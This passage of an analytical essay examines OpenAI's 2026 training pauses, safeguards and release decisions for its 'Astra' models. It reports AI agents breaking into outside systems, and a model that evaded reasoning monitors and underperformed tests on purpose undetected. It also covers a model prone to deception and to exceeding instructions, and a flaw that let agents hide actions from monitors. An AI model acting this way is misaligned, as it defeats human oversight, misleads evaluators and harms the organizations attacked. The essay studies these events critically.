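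OpenAI assessed each kind of work separately and moved safety research to the new environments first. On August 18, much of its work was still waiting, and it was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs provided more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Fortune reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

The new security controls were meant to ensure that a single failure could not give a model access to the internet. OpenAI also extended its monitoring and adopted a rule for stopping suspicious activity. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, its responders had linked suspicious activity to one of the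 company's own tests and advised that there was no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff are supposed to stop the activity if they are unsure, and the decision no longer depends on an executive hearing about the problem in time.

On August 28 OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra. It rated Astra Critical on September 1 and began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra two days later. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI explained why it considered the safeguards good enough. When tested with attempts to get around its limits on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation modeled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

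OpenAI released the model in stages, as Anthropic had with Mythos. Organizations in a program called Daybreak got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI warned other customers that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

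OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra acknowledged a serious weakness in monitoring. The company's monitors read the model's reasoning to detect bad intentions, but Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to. Monitoring was one of the three safeguards that OpenAI said it relied on, along with alignment and security. The company went ahead because other tests suggested that Astra was less likely to misbehave in the first place. But the model could also perform badly in a test on purpose without the monitors noticing, which makes its good results less reassuring. OpenAI was willing to delay Astra to build safeguards, but it did not wait until all of them worked well.

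### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Another incident occurred in September despite the new controls, and OpenAI announced a second pause on September 25. This time the company also stopped using its most advanced models internally, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. For a few days, OpenAI therefore gave up the research advantage that Anthropic had kept when it withheld Mythos Preview.

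OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as AI developed, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It also barred frontier models from the internet during training. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, six days after the announcement, but did not say so until October 23, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

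No outsider is known to have checked whether OpenAI was ready to resume. On October 22, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Six days may be enough to close a security gap, but it is very little time to find out why models try to get through such gaps. OpenAI's description of its work is mostly about containing the models.

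OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, during this pause and the day before its annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks performed without human help (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). The New York Times said the model had not met OpenAI's safety standards (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

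OpenAI's head of safety systems had explained that the model was more prone than its predecessors to deception and to exceeding its instructions. These faults are especially dangerous in a model meant to work unsupervised, because nobody is watching when it exceeds its instructions and it may not report truthfully what it did. They were also a step backward, since less than four weeks earlier OpenAI had justified releasing GPT-6 Astra partly because it was better at staying within its instructions.

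OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out at the beginning of October, customers waited less than eight weeks longer for a better model. The wait is reassuring if OpenAI used it to fix the earlier model's faults, but if GPT-6.2 Astra deceives testers about as often, OpenAI only postponed accepting the risk. Comparing both models' results on the same tests would show which happened.

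### Who made the decisions

OpenAI did not name the people who made these decisions in its August and September announcements. The evidence about who was responsible varies by decision.

The researchers' test results and the framework were much of the reason OpenAI halted work on Astra. Once the company could not rule out a Critical rating, its own rules required stronger safeguards during development. An executive who wanted to continue as before would have had to break a published promise. But OpenAI had never rated a model Critical, so its staff had to define the safeguards while trying to finish the model. They could continue any work that met the new controls, so the halt was partial from the start.

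The first training pause probably depended more on executives. The Associated Press dated it to July, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" for the models it was developing. Altman publicly took responsibility for the slowdown. He told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment" and that safety was "more important than any company's momentum". His remarks appear on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

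Executives, the safety team or the board's committee could have made the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. The safety team had two written grounds for objecting. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. On September 1, it had said that a model with Astra's hacking ability must meet "a very high standard for alignment", because such a model could cause serious harm even without a malicious user. A successor with at least the same ability and worse behavior would have had trouble meeting that standard.

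The Safety and Security Committee may not have needed to use its power to halt the release. Executives who know a committee can stop a launch have a reason to cancel a doubtful one themselves, and the safety team can remind them of the committee's power. The committee's minutes would show whether it had asked about GPT-6.1 Astra before September 28.

The safety staff's doubts clearly counted for more in 2026 than they had in the GPT-4o launches. In 2024 the launch date limited the tests, but in 2026 OpenAI changed one launch date and cancelled another launch because of test results. As far as is known, OpenAI had also not publicly committed to a particular day in October for GPT-6.1 Astra, so it could cancel that launch with less embarrassment.

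### The postponed stock listing

In September 2026 OpenAI ruled out a stock listing that year, although it had already filed confidentially for one. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that the company was prioritizing safety as concerns grew over the pace of AI development.

The explanation is plausible. A company selling shares to the public must tell buyers about anything likely to affect its business, and a training pause of unknown length could affect it a great deal. Once listed, the company reports revenue every quarter, so shareholders would quickly see the cost of a delayed model. Executives who expected to pause again had good reason to postpone that scrutiny.

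OpenAI also had business reasons to postpone its listing. It spent more than two and a half times its revenue in 2025. In the autumn of 2026 it was still investigating what its agents had done, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity. Investors might have demanded a lower price until they knew how many of those organizations would make claims against the company. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have postponed the listing for safety alone.

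The decision may have hurt OpenAI more than either training pause. Anthropic's listing in November raised $81.3 billion, which suggests that public investors would invest heavily in an AI developer that warned them of catastrophic risks. OpenAI went without public investors' money in 2026 and remained dependent on private investors, who can attach conditions to their funding. Its employees also had to wait longer to sell their shares freely.

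Postponing the listing therefore spared OpenAI quarterly pressure from the stock market but left it with less cash to draw on if it delayed another launch.

### How much OpenAI gave up

Altman said on August 18 that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). But Gina Neff, who runs a Cambridge research center on technology and democracy, called it "safety by press release", tbreak reported.

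OpenAI had a lot to lose by waiting. At its launch, GPT-6 Astra scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index of AI ability, and lower than models from Anthropic and Meta, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026). It did better on coding, matching Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost. Constellation Research judged in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI was releasing models more slowly than its rivals. Anthropic's leaders had said it is very hard for a company that isn't in the lead to withhold a model, and OpenAI was in roughly that position when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

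OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is trivial for a company that spent $34 billion in 2025. The monitoring is more expensive, adding roughly 20% to the cost of running the models being monitored. Unlike the cost of a pause, this expense continues for as long as OpenAI requires the monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also shut down an unreleased model that had taken part in the attack.

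OpenAI probably wasted less computing power during the training pauses than their length suggests. Altman said the company had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity to serve customers, and soon halted sign-ups for its most expensive plan, so it had other uses for any machines it could reassign.

If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised sales by 5% over eight weeks, cancelling it cost OpenAI roughly $150 million in sales, less than two days of the company's 2025 spending. This estimate uses the revenue rate OpenAI expected to reach by the end of 2025, slightly more than $20 billion a year, or about $3.1 billion in eight weeks. The loss would be larger if revenue had grown since, or if customers switched to a rival and stayed. It would be smaller if most customers were content with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI continued to sell.

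The other view is that events left OpenAI little choice. Employees across the industry had already called for a slower pace, and in August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, urging them to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", B360 Nepal reported. Businesses that might give OpenAI's agents access to their systems also had reason to ask whether the company could control those agents.

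Neither the employees' appeal nor the senator's letter had legal force, and President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But his administration had used an export control order against Anthropic in June, so OpenAI's leaders could not rule out government action against their own company after another serious incident. By pausing voluntarily, they could choose what to stop and when to restart.

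This pressure explains the first pause well. A company whose models have just broken into someone else's systems needs to secure its own before continuing, so even executives who cared only about profit would probably have stopped some work. The better evidence of restraint is that OpenAI kept the largest run on hold after the two weeks ended, when it had already announced its new safeguards and could have presented the matter as closed.

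But OpenAI's choice was not inevitable. On August 14, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI may therefore have lost less ground to its closest rival than its executives feared. Both companies paused without an agreement and remained among the leading developers. Their pauses were far too short to rebut Anthropic's argument against stopping for years, but they weaken any claim that a company in this race can't stop for a few weeks.

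Public pressure explains the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra less well. OpenAI found the model's faults in its own tests, and no outsider is known to have complained about them. It could have described the problem and released the model with stricter monitoring, much as it had released GPT-6 Astra despite the weakness in its monitors. But business customers have little use for an agent that lies about its work, and a second attack like the one on Hugging Face would have been disastrous for sales. OpenAI probably gave up some short-term revenue to protect its reputation and the public, but its leaders did not have to choose between safety and the company's long-term interest.

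Some of the resulting safeguards may not last, because executives are not bound to keep them. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version could commit OpenAI to the 30-minute rule and the ban on internet access during training. It could also raise the threshold for Critical, now that one of OpenAI's products has crossed it, much as Anthropic removed a threshold that Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly reached. Before it began rewriting the rules, OpenAI at least applied its highest threshold to Astra and accepted a delay.
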